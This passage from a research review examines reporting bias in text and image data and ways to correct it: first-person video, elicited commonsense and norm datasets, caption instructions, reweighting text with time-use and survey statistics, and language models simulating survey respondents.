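Ego4D, released in 2021, comes closer to a record of ordinary life. More than 900 people in nine countries wore cameras while they cooked, shopped, worked or played games, and produced over 3,000 hours of first-person video. Most of it is unscripted, so it includes waiting, walking and looking for things, which stories usually leave out. But the research teams recruited particular kinds of people and often sought out particular activities, so the share of the video that shows cooking is not a reliable estimate of the share of their time people spend cooking. Time-use surveys are a much better source for that.

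The footage may be more representative within an activity than across activities. Someone who agrees to film an hour of cooking records the routine moments as well as the mishaps. Ego4D could therefore be more useful for learning how often cooks wash their hands than how often people cook.

### Norms in first-person video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses video clips from Ego4D to test whether models know how people ought to behave in a physical situation. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping would be cooperative, but stepping in after them might be unsafe. The model is given five possible responses and must choose the most appropriate one, choose the best justification for it, and mark every sensible response.

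The benchmark has 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips. The researchers had an AI model draft the answers, then used other models to filter out implausible options, as well as questions that models could answer without the video. Two people checked each remaining question, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The table shows how often models got both the action and the justification right.

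| What the model received | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 21.2% |
| Question and a written description of the scene | 21.0% | 30.7% |
| Question and frames from the video | 39.8% | 45.3% |

People averaged 92.4%. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and newer models may do better.

Rezaei and colleagues take the low scores without video as evidence that norms like these require seeing the situation. That is true of these questions, but partly because the researchers had removed questions that models could answer without seeing the video. A fairly weak model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, also wrote the descriptions and may have left out important details. Still, o3-mini scored 41.5% using only the descriptions, slightly more than GPT-4o did with the video, so good reasoning can apparently make up for some missing visual detail.

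When the researchers examined the reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions, they attributed more than 70% of the errors to misjudging which actions were sensible or which norm should take priority. They attributed fewer than a quarter to misperceiving the scene.

EgoNormia covers injunctive norms, which are about what people should do, so it can't be used to estimate how often people help a stuck hiking partner. The researchers chose varied situations and focused on those where norms conflict, so routine behavior is under-represented. All the annotators were in the United States, although the video came from several countries.

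### Learning a norm by watching

Rezaei and colleagues come closest to teaching a model norms with video, rather than only testing it, in a retrieval experiment. For each new clip, their system finds the five most similar cases in EgoNormia and adds them to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score on held-out questions from 39.8% to 49.2%. Five random cases raised it only to 41.3%, so the benefit came mostly from finding relevant ones. On 11 clips recorded for research on robot assistants, retrieval raised GPT-4o's correct answers from one to five, which is promising, but the sample is very small.

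The retrieved cases came with human-checked answers, so GPT-4o was learning from human judgments, and the video mainly helped the system find the right ones. The experiment does not show that a model can work out a norm by watching people follow it.

To test whether a model can learn norms from video itself, researchers could train one copy on unlabeled footage from one setting, such as shops where customers queue, and a second copy on written accounts of the same footage. They would then ask both copies about rules that nobody in the footage states. They could check answers about descriptive norms against counts from separate recordings, but would need ratings from people to check answers about injunctive norms. If the first copy did better, it would have learned something from the video that the second did not learn from the written accounts.

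Learning what is ordinary from video may be difficult. In NormGym, models learned hardly anything from watching other agents comply with a rule, though training on video might work better. Most video also reaches a model with text attached, such as a title or a transcript, and people leave things out of this text too, as Kamath and colleagues found with captions. Training a model to match video with its description does little to teach it what the description never mentions. Misra and colleagues' method for separating what is present from what is mentioned could help, but they tested it only on photos.

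### What a camera cannot correct

More footage does not help if people behave differently when they know they are on camera. Suppose 60% of people normally wash their hands before cooking, but 90% do so while wearing a camera (invented figures). Another thousand hours of video would only make the estimate of 90% more precise. This error would make people look better behaved than they are, whereas stories about violations make them look worse. The two errors might partly cancel out, but nobody could know by how much without a reference measurement. Hidden cameras would avoid this error, but filming people without their consent is a far more serious problem.

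Some of the context also lies outside the frame. A video may show someone walking into a meeting at 9:04, but whether they are late depends on when the meeting was supposed to start. A clip of someone taking a coat from a hook looks the same whether or not the coat is theirs. A model could often guess from how people behave, but its guesses would come from what it had already learned about meetings and coats.

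Approval is even harder to see. If everyone in office footage keeps their shoes on, the reason could be a rule against bare feet, a shared habit nobody cares about, or a cold floor. A frown or a reprimand would help distinguish these, but people seldom give one when everybody complies. EgoNormia got around this by having annotators judge which action was right.

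## Asking people for what usually happens

People who would never write that bananas are yellow will say so if someone asks what color bananas are. Researchers use the term elicitation for asking people directly for information they would not volunteer. It works because a fact too obvious to volunteer becomes informative when it answers a question.

### Statements, scripts and stories

In the early 2000s, the Open Mind Common Sense project had volunteers write down the most basic things a person knows. ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases with labeled links between them, began with these statements. For example, one link records that a dog has a tail. Most of ConceptNet now comes from other sources. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) reports over 21 million links, 18.1 million of them from the online dictionary Wiktionary. The links also don't show how often something happens,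 so there is one recording that a car is for driving but none recording that most cars spend most of the day parked.

Other researchers paid online workers to list the steps of routine activities, such as ironing clothes. *Learning Semantic Script Knowledge with Event Embeddings* (2013) used about 30 lists per activity, and a later collection, DeScript, has 4,000 lists for 40 activities. *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts* (2019) describes as a limitation that another collection, OMICS, covers only mundane indoor activities, but this is an advantage for correcting reporting bias. For *proScript* (2021), workers named five to seven core events per activity and estimated how long each takes, which people rarely write down. But the limit of seven encourages workers to leave out small steps.

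Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, questioned people specifically because of reporting bias in text. They showed workers an event, such as one person making another's coffee, and asked what the person typically needs to do first, what happens next and how everyone feels. One answer was that the person needs to put the coffee in the filter, which hardly any story would mention. The answers yielded 877,000 if-then statements, and other workers judged 86.2% of a sample valid.

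But the 24,000 events came from stories, blogs, books and a list of idioms, and Sap and colleagues favored phrases that appear often in those sources. A common event that nobody writes about was therefore unlikely to be included. ATOMIC also doesn't estimate how common each answer is. For example, it accepts both brewing coffee and buying it as things someone may have done before drinking it.

Asking for stories can bring the bias back more directly, because a request for a story is partly a request for something unusual. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) collected 49,255 five-sentence stories about everyday life, known as ROCStories. The stories didn't have to be dramatic, but something had to happen between the beginning and the end. The good examples shown to workers included one in which a hurricane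 washes away a family's beach house and another in which a girl cheats on an exam. A pleasant account of going to concerts and restaurants was an example of what not to write. Even so, the stories are probably more ordinary than the news.

### The same photos under different instructions

The best controlled evidence on elicitation comes from image captions. Kamath and colleagues extended their audit of LAION's web captions to three other collections. They again discarded keyword matches that didn't describe something in the picture, such as "jeans under $25."

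| Collection | Source of the text | Spatial relation | Count | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Web users | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | Paid annotators | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | GPT-4 and academic datasets | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | Annotators and academic datasets | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions.

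GPT-4 wrote much of the LLaVA-1.5 data, which has the same gaps as human captions and also contains mistakes. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the texts, but only about half of these gave a real count of something in the picture. Many of the rest were wrong, as were some statements about left and right. So a language model that replaces annotators still needs careful instructions.

Kamath and colleagues next tested whether scale makes up for the missing details. They gave multiple-choice questions to 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, which differed in size and had trained on up to two billion LAION captions. One set of questions tested whether the models could tell if one household object was on, under, to the left of or to the right of another. More computation did not help with spatial relations or with telling before from after. It barely helped with negation, where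 the models did worse than random guessing because they ignored the word "not." It did help with counting, the most common of the four skills in the captions, but matching people would have taken several orders of magnitude more computation.

This seems to conflict with the finding that larger language models learned typical colors. Kamath and colleagues explain that colors are easier to learn because they look much the same on different objects. A model can learn black from shoes and recognize it on a horse, but the moments before a game look nothing like the moments before an exam.

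Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either. In the one model tested, accuracy on counting fell from 43.4% to 23.3%, and only negation improved, from 11.5% to 15.5%. The paper concludes that speakers of all languages omit these details, but results from one model are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Their conclusion about scale also applies better to OpenCLIP than to large models in general. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 97.6% on spatial relations and 97.0% on before and after, but only 64.7% on negation. OpenAI has not published o1's training data, so we can't tell whether scale, better captions or something else explains these scores.

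To isolate the effect of instructions, the researchers had annotators caption the same 100 COCO photos under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of detail. Each caption had to be at least eight words long, with no upper limit. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind of detail.

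| Instructions | Spatial relation | Count | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Written by the researchers | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Captions containing negation rose from 2 under COCO's instructions to 52 under the new ones, and captions with language about before and after rose from 2 to 44. The second comparison is unfair to COCO, whose instructions tell annotators not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. But the instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, which asked for counts and positions, produced no more of this language than COCO's, so the improvement looks real.

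Asking for longer captions did not work. When the researchers required at least 50 words, again with COCO's instructions, 10 of 50 captions contained a spatial relation and 25 a count, about double the earlier rates. None contained a negation or anything about before and after. Annotators with more space wrote more of what they were already inclined to mention, and the extra length gave them no reason to mention what a photo did not show.

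Instructions mostly failed to carry over between skills for the same reason. Someone asked for counts has a reason to state the number of people in a photo, but not to state what will happen next. So whoever writes the instructions has to know in advance what people leave out. Kamath and colleagues could predict four kinds of omission from Grice's maxims. A list for social norms would be far longer, and the strongest norms might be the hardest to think of.

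Better captions are useful only if models learn from them. The researchers could not afford to collect a large training set with their own instructions, so they tested TallyQA, an existing dataset of counting questions, as a substitute. They mixed 9,000 of its examples with 17,138 ordinary training examples for LLaVA-1.5. About 39% of the combined examples involved counting, the same share as in the captions written under their instructions.

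After training on this mix, the model's accuracy on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data, about 7% of which involves counting, raised it to 50.7%. The extra counting data therefore added 3.7 points, or about 19 of the test's 507 questions. Some of this gain may come from practice at answering counting questions, since the test used the same format. The researchers did not run a similar experiment for negation or for before and after, where their instructions had changed the captions most.

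### Where the situations come from

Two large collections of norms show how much depends on what annotators are responding to. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) showed workers one-sentence situations and asked them to write rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Workers were to explain the basics of good conduct as they would to a five-year-old. They wrote 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations.

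About 71% of the situations came from places where people discuss conflicts and misdeeds. The Reddit forum r/confessions supplied 32,000, another forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute supplied 30,000, and the advice column Dear Abby supplied 12,000. The other 30,000 came from ROCStories. The source affected the rules workers wrote. A forum post about uninviting a friend from a wedding led them to write about when it is acceptable to withdraw an invitation, while a ROCStories sentence about someone asking friends for help led to the rule that it is okay to ask your friends about something you need to know.

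Suppose people write a post for one in 100 weddings that end in a quarrel, but for only one in 100,000 that go smoothly. Quarrels will then be overrepresented a thousandfold relative to smooth weddings among the situations, however carefully workers judge each one. Their judgments may still be sound, but the number of rules on a topic reflects what people confess and argue about.

Workers rated how many people would agree with each rule and how much cultural pressure they felt about the action, but not how many people do it. One of the ratings also combines "expected" and "OK" into a single answer. The example in the instructions is showing up to work on time, which is expected rather than merely OK.

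Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, reversed the procedure by starting with behaviors. They took 129 settings, such as elevators and buses, from ConceptNet and from labels of movie scenes, and had GPT-3 list roles and behaviors for each. Annotators then described the circumstances in which each behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected, which produced 155,000 norms. Drinking coffee in a café, for example, is okay for a customer but unexpected for a barista at work.

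The advantage is that someone considers each behavior in each setting, whether or not it would make a good story. But Ziems and colleagues wanted difficult examples, so they also asked GPT-3 for unexpected behaviors and paid annotators a bonus for every condition they added. NormBank therefore contains many unusual combinations, and the share of its norms labeled "unexpected" does not show how often people do unexpected things.

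Its labels also mix descriptive and injunctive norms. A behavior counts as "unexpected" if it is taboo or just very unlikely. Growing tomatoes outdoors in freezing weather gets the same label as a dentist spitting at work, though only the spitting would upset people. A model trained on these labels could learn that rare behavior is wrong.

Judgments about such specific situations can also be unreliable. When other people checked a sample of NormBank's situations, they judged only 55% correct, compared with 61% of those written by a version of GPT-3. Ziems and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 often gave more typical examples, which are presumably easier to agree on.

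Training RoBERTa, an older Facebook model, on NormBank before a test of moral dilemmas raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 71.1%. But training it instead on Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, raised accuracy to 70.9%, so NormBank's format and detail added little on that test. Neither result shows whether the model learned how often people follow norms.

A sample of ordinary moments would be a better source of situations for this purpose. Researchers could signal people's phones at random times, as Hofmann and colleagues did, and ask what is happening. Annotators could then judge those situations instead of confessions.

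### Wording the questions

The word "normal" is best avoided because people combine what is common and what is ideal into a single idea of what is normal, according to *To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence*. Even clearer wording may not keep the two apart. In an experiment described in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, children aged 4 to 13 who learned that a group commonly listens to a certain kind of music then disapproved of a member who listened to something else. Adults in 30 European countries also tended to rate questionable acts, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, as more justifiable if they thought the acts were more frequent.

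So it is safer to ask about frequency and approval in separate questions, and perhaps to ask different people, so that one answer can't influence the other.

Researchers measuring approval should also ask annotators for their own opinions. *Modelling social norms* describes pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that others think differently from them. If everyone in an office privately thinks answering emails at midnight is unnecessary but assumes colleagues expect it, asking them what most people think will produce the wrong answer. Forbes and colleagues asked workers to guess how many people would agree, whereas Strimling and colleagues averaged people's own ratings.

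A specific setting and role make the question easier to answer and reduce the chance that annotators imagine different things. Some possible wordings:

| Aim | Vague question | More useful question |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how often people are on time | "Is it normal to be on time for meetings?" | "Think of the last meeting you had at work. Were you there when it started?" |
| Find out whether people mind lateness | "What do most people think of being late?" | "A nurse arrives ten minutes late to take over from a colleague. How appropriate is that, from 0 to 9?" |
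| Find out what people do on a flight | "What happens on a flight?" | "Which of these 30 things did you do on your last flight?" |

### Choosing annotators and checking their answers

The number of annotators matters more for frequencies than for simple facts. Three people are enough to establish that bananas are usually yellow. But if each of three people reports whether they were on time for their last meeting, the estimate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. With n independent answers, the standard error of an estimated share p is

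√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the true share is 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 50 people and 1 point with 1,000. For ratings of approval, 50 people may be plenty. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers rate each of 400 rules, though rules in the whole collection averaged little more than one set of ratings each. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* notes that the 400 rules come equally from the four sources, so this subset at least allows a fair comparison of confessions with everyday stories.

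Adding more annotators does not help if they all lack the same knowledge. Of the 137 workers on Social Chemistry 101, 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. NormBank's annotators also lived in the United States. One of them wrote that honoring your ancestors is normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, but another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. A majority vote among Americans could easily remove correct information like this, so developers should ask members of a group about that group's norms.

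Limiting how much each person contributes also helps. One worker wrote 3,057 of the ROCStories submissions, about 6% of the total, so a single person's idea of everyday life could noticeably affect a model.

Annotators can now have a language model write their answers, which would defeat the purpose of asking people, since the model may have the same bias that developers are trying to correct. Traditional checks do little to catch this. Paik and colleagues rejected workers who didn't say that spinach is green, but any current model would pass that check.

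Developers can question a small group in person and compare their answers with those collected online. If the online answers are much closer to what popular models give, something is probably wrong with the online data. Developers could also record whether people type or paste their answers, or collect speech, as PixMo's developers did for captions. None of these checks is conclusive, because a worker can retype a model's answer or read it aloud. Rejecting answers merely because they sound like a model's would also penalize people who write carefully.

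### Forgotten steps and flattering answers

Even honest annotators forget to mention what they do automatically. For *InScript*, Modi, Anikina and colleagues (2017) asked workers to describe routine activities as if explaining them to a child. The instruction was sensible, because a child lacks an adult's background knowledge, and it produced simple, explicit stories. But in the stories about flying, more than a third of the workers mentioned fastening their seat belt and none mentioned unfastening it. Modi and colleagues then created a label for fastening the belt but not for unfastening it, so the annotations have the same gap.

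People forget small activities even when they record their day. In *Developing a Method to Test the Validity of 24 Hour Time Use*, 14 people kept a diary while wearing a camera. The camera images, supplemented by interviews, showed an average of 41.1 activities a day, while the diaries listed 19.2. The average time spent on each broad type of activity was similar in both. So diaries may be good enough for estimating how long people spend cooking, but not how often they wash their hands.

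A checklist helps people report steps they would otherwise forget, because recognizing something is easier than recalling it. But someone still has to think of steps like "undo your seat belt" when writing the list. Researchers could build it by writing down everything people do in a few hours of video, then ask a larger group which of these things they did on the last similar occasion.

People also give answers that make them look good. According to *A comparison of self-report, systematic observation and third-party judgments of church attendance*, they tend to over-report behavior that their group considers good and under-report behavior it considers bad, most often on subjects with strong social norms. Some believe their own answers, while others are trying to make an impression. Suppose 70% of people wash their hands before cooking, and a third of the rest claim that they do. The survey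 result will be 80%, and a model trained to match it will over-correct.

Asking about other people reduces the incentive to flatter, but it can reintroduce reporting bias. Annotators know about their colleagues partly from gossip, and the participants in Hofmann and colleagues' study heard about far more immoral acts than moral ones. An annotator who has heard three stories about a colleague's lateness may overestimate how often that colleague is late, for the same reason a language model would.

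People are also poor at estimating how often they do things themselves. In *A validity study of self-reported daily texting frequency*, young adults' answers matched their phone bills only 26% of the time. Asking about the last occasion avoids this because people only have to remember one event, and the researchers can calculate the frequency from everyone's answers. But they would need to allow for how many meetings each person attends, or someone with one meeting a month would count as much as someone with ten a week.

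Another option is to have people keep a full diary of their day. *Attaching metabolic expenditures to standard occupational classification systems* reports that such diaries give more valid data than questionnaires about particular activities. They are expensive to collect, but statistical agencies and research institutes in more than 20 European countries already do.

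## Reweighting text with time-use and survey statistics

Surveys can also correct text that already exists, by supplying the proportions for reweighting it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a survey with categories that a program can recognize in text.
2. Sort the mentions in the text into those categories.
3. For each category, divide its share of the survey by its share of the text.
4. Use the result as a weight for every mention in that category.

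In a count, a mention with a weight of 2 counts twice. In training, the weight multiplies the adjustment to the network after that example. Developers can instead repeat examples. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) repeats labels from under-represented kinds of annotators until the pool resembles the population.

### What the surveys record

For the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), the Bureau of Labor Statistics telephones about 10,000 US residents a year and asks what they did the previous day. Interviewers record each activity, its start and end times and, for most activities, its location. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,307 respondents with recorded earnings. On average, these respondents spent 578 minutes a day on sleep and personal care, 266 on leisure, 247 on work and 349 on everything else.

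Time-use surveys elsewhere usually divide the day into 10-minute episodes. *A multi-sourced data and agent-based approach for complementing Time Use Surveys* (2023) notes that they may therefore completely miss acts like boiling a kettle or opening a window, and that most countries run them only about once a decade.

Other surveys ask about particular kinds of behavior. Those that Plečko and colleagues used include the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, which covers exercise, and the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which covers alcohol and drugs.

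*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) uses two international surveys of moral approval. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rate behaviors on a 10-point scale. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, people in 39 countries classified each of eight behaviors as morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Researchers can use figures like these to reweight moral judgments in text, such as condemnations of divorce, but not how often people in the text get divorced.

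### Where the method comes from

Statisticians developed these weights for samples of people. The paper on the software package *balance* (2023) explains post-stratification, in which statisticians sort respondents into cells, such as women under 30, and weight each respondent by the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If young women make up 10% of the population but 5% of the sample, each young woman in the sample counts twice.

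Inverse-probability weighting instead gives each person a weight of one divided by their estimated chance of being in the sample. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) used it for a survey of the site's readers. The study compared respondents with a random sample of readers 25 times as large, and gave less weight to the kinds of reader who had been more likely to respond.

For mentions, the two methods come to the same thing. An event's share of the text is proportional to its real-world frequency times its mention rate, so dividing the real share by the text's share leaves the inverse of the mention rate:

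weight ∝ f / (f × m) = 1 / m

Reweighting is therefore a simple mention model, with one fixed mention rate per category. This is a limitation, since Misra and colleagues gained little from their photo captions until they let the rate vary by photo.

Weights are also specific to the collection of text they were calculated for. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) warns that a survey weight depends on the whole survey, even though it looks like a fact about one respondent. Similarly, weights calculated for sports pages would be wrong for business pages, which have different mention rates.

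### Cars, motorcycles and planes

This worked example uses figures from Gordon and Van Durme, who compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with how often phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" appear in Google's web text. The last four columns are derived from their figures.

| | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash | Share of crashes | Share of mentions | Weight |
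|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.40 | 97.71% | 66.70% | 1.465 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.65 | 2.28% | 10.27% | 0.222 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 | 0.0019% | 23.03% | 0.000081 |

A plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. After weighting, the 603,933 mentions of plane crashes count as 49, and car crashes make up 97.71% of the total, the same share as in the official figures.

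This match is not evidence that the correction is right, because the weights were chosen to make the text match the official figures exactly. The text would have matched them just as well if they had been wrong.

The figures are a poor match for the text. They cover crashes in one country in one year, while web pages from around 2006 discuss crashes from anywhere and any decade, including fictional ones. Gordon and Van Durme's table counts any event in which a plane was damaged, but a total of 83 probably leaves out small private planes. These problems are too small to explain a ratio of 18,000, but they could easily make the plane weight wrong by a factor of ten.

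The reference statistics must also fit the question. The weighted text gives motorcycles their correct 2% of crashes, but a model trained on it could wrongly rate them as safer than cars. Motorcycles crash about three times as often per mile traveled, once every 122,209 miles compared with once every 387,562 for cars. To correct a model's estimates of danger, developers would need figures for miles traveled as well as crashes.

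### How much text is left

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the crashes, this comes to about 1.83 million of the 2.62 million mentions, or 70%. The loss is modest because car crashes, the most common event, already have plenty of mentions.

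The loss is far greater when writers leave out the ordinary case. Take Knext's 31,168 claims about people being late and 14 about people being on time, and suppose 90% of arrivals are on time. To match that rate, each on-time claim gets a weight of about 2,005 and each late claim a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size of the 31,182 claims is then 17. If three of the 14 on-time claims came from a novel about a man obsessed with punctuality, that novel would supply more than a fifth of what a model learned about being on time.

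Statisticians often cap large weights to limit this problem. A cap of 100 makes the estimate steadier by raising the effective sample size to about 145, but it also removes most of the correction, lowering the weighted share of punctual arrivals from 90% to 31%.

### What the weights leave uncorrected

Reweighting cannot recover an event that the text never mentions, because zero mentions multiplied by any weight is still zero. For example, none of Modi and colleagues' stories about flying mentions unfastening a seat belt.

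Weighting also corrects only the balance between categories. It relies on the cases people mention being representative of their category, and often they aren't. People presumably write more about fatal car crashes than about dented bumpers, so the weighted text would have the right proportion of car crashes, but too many of those crashes would be fatal.

Routine behavior has the same problem, because people tend to mention it when it is unexpected. Someone who writes "for once, he was on time" is describing a person who is usually late. In the Knext example, each claim that someone was on time has about 20,000 times the weight of a claim that someone was late. A model trained with these weights might learn that people are usually on time, but also that people find it surprising.

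Diary categories are often too coarse for norms. A diary may record that someone started work at 9:04, but not that the shift began at 9:00. No time-use category covers whether people greet their neighbors or wait their turn. Diaries also measure minutes, while text mostly describes events. Sleep and personal care take up 40% of the average day in Qi and colleagues' sample, but devoting 40% of a model's training text to them would be undesirable. Correcting proportions within an activity, such as how many arrivals are punctual, would be more sensible than making whole activities match their share of the day.

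Finally, a document is rarely about just one event. An article about a plane crash may also describe airports, weather and investigations, and if developers gave the whole article a weight of 0.000081, the model would learn practically nothing from it. They could instead weight individual sentences, or leave the text alone and adjust the model's estimates afterward.

### Reweighting phone records with diaries

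No one seems to have published an attempt to reweight a general collection of text to match time-use diaries. The closest tests use phone location data, which has a comparable bias because phones record some activities more reliably than others.

Sanchez, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys*, used phone data from 1.8 million devices in 11 US cities. For restaurants and cafés, grocery stores, and gyms, they divided the share of time in the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) by the share in the phone data, separately for each hour of the day and each of four income groups.

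They then used these ratios as weights to re-estimate how segregated each place is by income, from 0 (equal time from all four groups) to 1 (visitors from only one group). The average estimate changed by only 0.003 for restaurants and cafés, 0.008 for grocery stores and 0.02 for gyms, but the estimates for 43% of individual places changed by at least 0.05. The noon estimate for one place to eat in Boston rose from 0.55 to 0.73, largely because the weighting gave more weight to a group that already made up much of its clientele.

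The main difficulty was a shortage of diaries. Only 2,502 ATUS respondents lived in the 11 cities, and at some hours nobody in an income group had reported visiting a gym, so the ratio could not be calculated. Reweighting text would run into the same problem with any rare activity. Sanchez and colleagues also had no independent measure of segregation, so it is unclear whether the weighted estimates were more accurate.

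Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, provide a better test. They took one day from each of about 760,000 phone users in Phoenix, Boston and New York, and divided it into half-hour blocks labeled by activity. They sorted these days into typical patterns found in ATUS diaries, then weighted each user by two factors:

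weight ∝ (group's share of population / its share of users) × (pattern's share of the group's diaries / its share of the group's phone days)

The first factor corrects for who is in the data and the second for what they do. The weights reduced the distance between the phone data and the diaries by 14.8% for how people divide their time, but by only 0.65% for how often they move between types of place. The best evidence is that the distance fell by 17% for the overall shape of each day's movements, a measure the researchers had not used to make the weights.

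Most of the gap remained, even though reweighting had made the share of each pattern match the diaries. The phone days within a pattern must still have differed from the diary days, just as the punctual arrivals people write about may differ from those they don't mention.

Demographic weights, which correct for who is in the data, apparently did not help on their own. The combined weights brought the data 10.4% closer to the diaries than demographic weights did, and 9.7% closer than no weights.

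### Reweighting authors and adding survey answers

That result is discouraging for most existing work on text, which reweights authors. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2019) uses raking, a method that adjusts the sample to match the population on one characteristic at a time, such as age and then gender, and repeats until all of them match. *PoSSUM* (2025) has language models conduct polls of social media users and weights the results in a similar way. These methods can correct for having too many young authors, but if people of every age write about late trains and ignore punctual ones, no weighting of authors by age will correct that bias.

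In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) match personas, or short character descriptions, to real people by personality rather than demographics alone. They had a language model write more than 160,000 personas from the posts of blog, Reddit and Twitter users. A model then answered a personality questionnaire as each persona. For each one, the researchers calculated how much more common its answers were among a million real people than among the personas. They kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios, then sampled from these to favor personas whose answers were close to real ones.

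Hu and colleagues report that this reduced bias on seven sets of human responses. It corrects the mix of personalities, but the personas may still overstate how often unusual things happen, because their descriptions come from what people chose to post.

The most relevant experiment on norms adds text rather than reweighting it. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) turned individual answers to the World Values Survey into sentences of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]." Each answer became one sentence, so the new text expressed each view in the same proportion as the survey. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on these sentences and compared its estimates with the survey's average ratings.

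| What the researchers left out of training | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The smaller gain on new topics suggests that GPT-2 learned more about the surveyed topics than about morality in general. The training also lowered GPT-2's correlation with English speakers' ratings of widely shared norms, such as not killing people, from 0.80 to about 0.71. Newer models might retain more of what they learned before such training. The experiment also concerns approval, and there seems to be no equivalent experiment on how often people follow norms.

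Training models on survey data to teach them facts about behavior has had mixed results. Plečko and colleagues found that training on samples from their ten US datasets helped only a little. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), which tested 15 models against seven social surveys, reports preliminary evidence of significant gains from training on the relevant domain.

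### Having a model fill in the survey

Surveys leave out most everyday behavior. If a language model supplies the missing figures by answering as simulated respondents, those figures may have the same reporting bias they are supposed to correct, because the model learned from text.

Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, compared GPT-5.2 with 2,000 US adults. For each person, GPT-5.2 received a description with details such as age, income and politics, and answered the same questions. The average error was 14.5 percentage points per answer option. It was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The report comes from Verasight, a polling company that has a commercial interest in showing that simulated respondents do badly, but Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* gives detailed results for some of the questions, including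 these:

| Question | Answer | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do you unplug from all devices for at least an hour for your wellbeing? | Daily | 25% | 0% |
| | A few times per month | 11% | 53% |
| | Never | 16% | 0% |
| In the last six months, how often was it easy to get the health care you needed? | Always | 43% | 0% |
| | Sometimes | 15% | 60% |

The health care answers seem to reflect reporting bias, since people are more likely to write about a canceled operation than a routine appointment. But GPT-5.2 also avoided the extreme answers to the question about devices, so it may simply tend to give moderate ones.

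How the model is asked also matters. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as various people, 50 times for each combination of person and question. It gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations. Adding up such answers exaggerates the share of the most popular option, even if the model can describe how opinions vary.

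When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to estimate what percentage of the public would give each answer, an average of 22% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey, compared with 46% for the simulated respondents. Plečko and colleagues found a similar difference. The best models scored 22 out of 100 when asked, for example, whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and 41 when asked for the probability. It is therefore better to ask a model for a frequency directly, though the remaining errors are still large.

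Models may do better on routine activities. In a simulated survey on disaster preparedness, *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) found that demographic details were enough to predict routine time use, and that adding information about individuals made practically no difference. *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared invented travel diaries with a real household travel survey. The language model's diaries scored 0.692 for realism, compared with 0.628 for those from a conventional statistical model.

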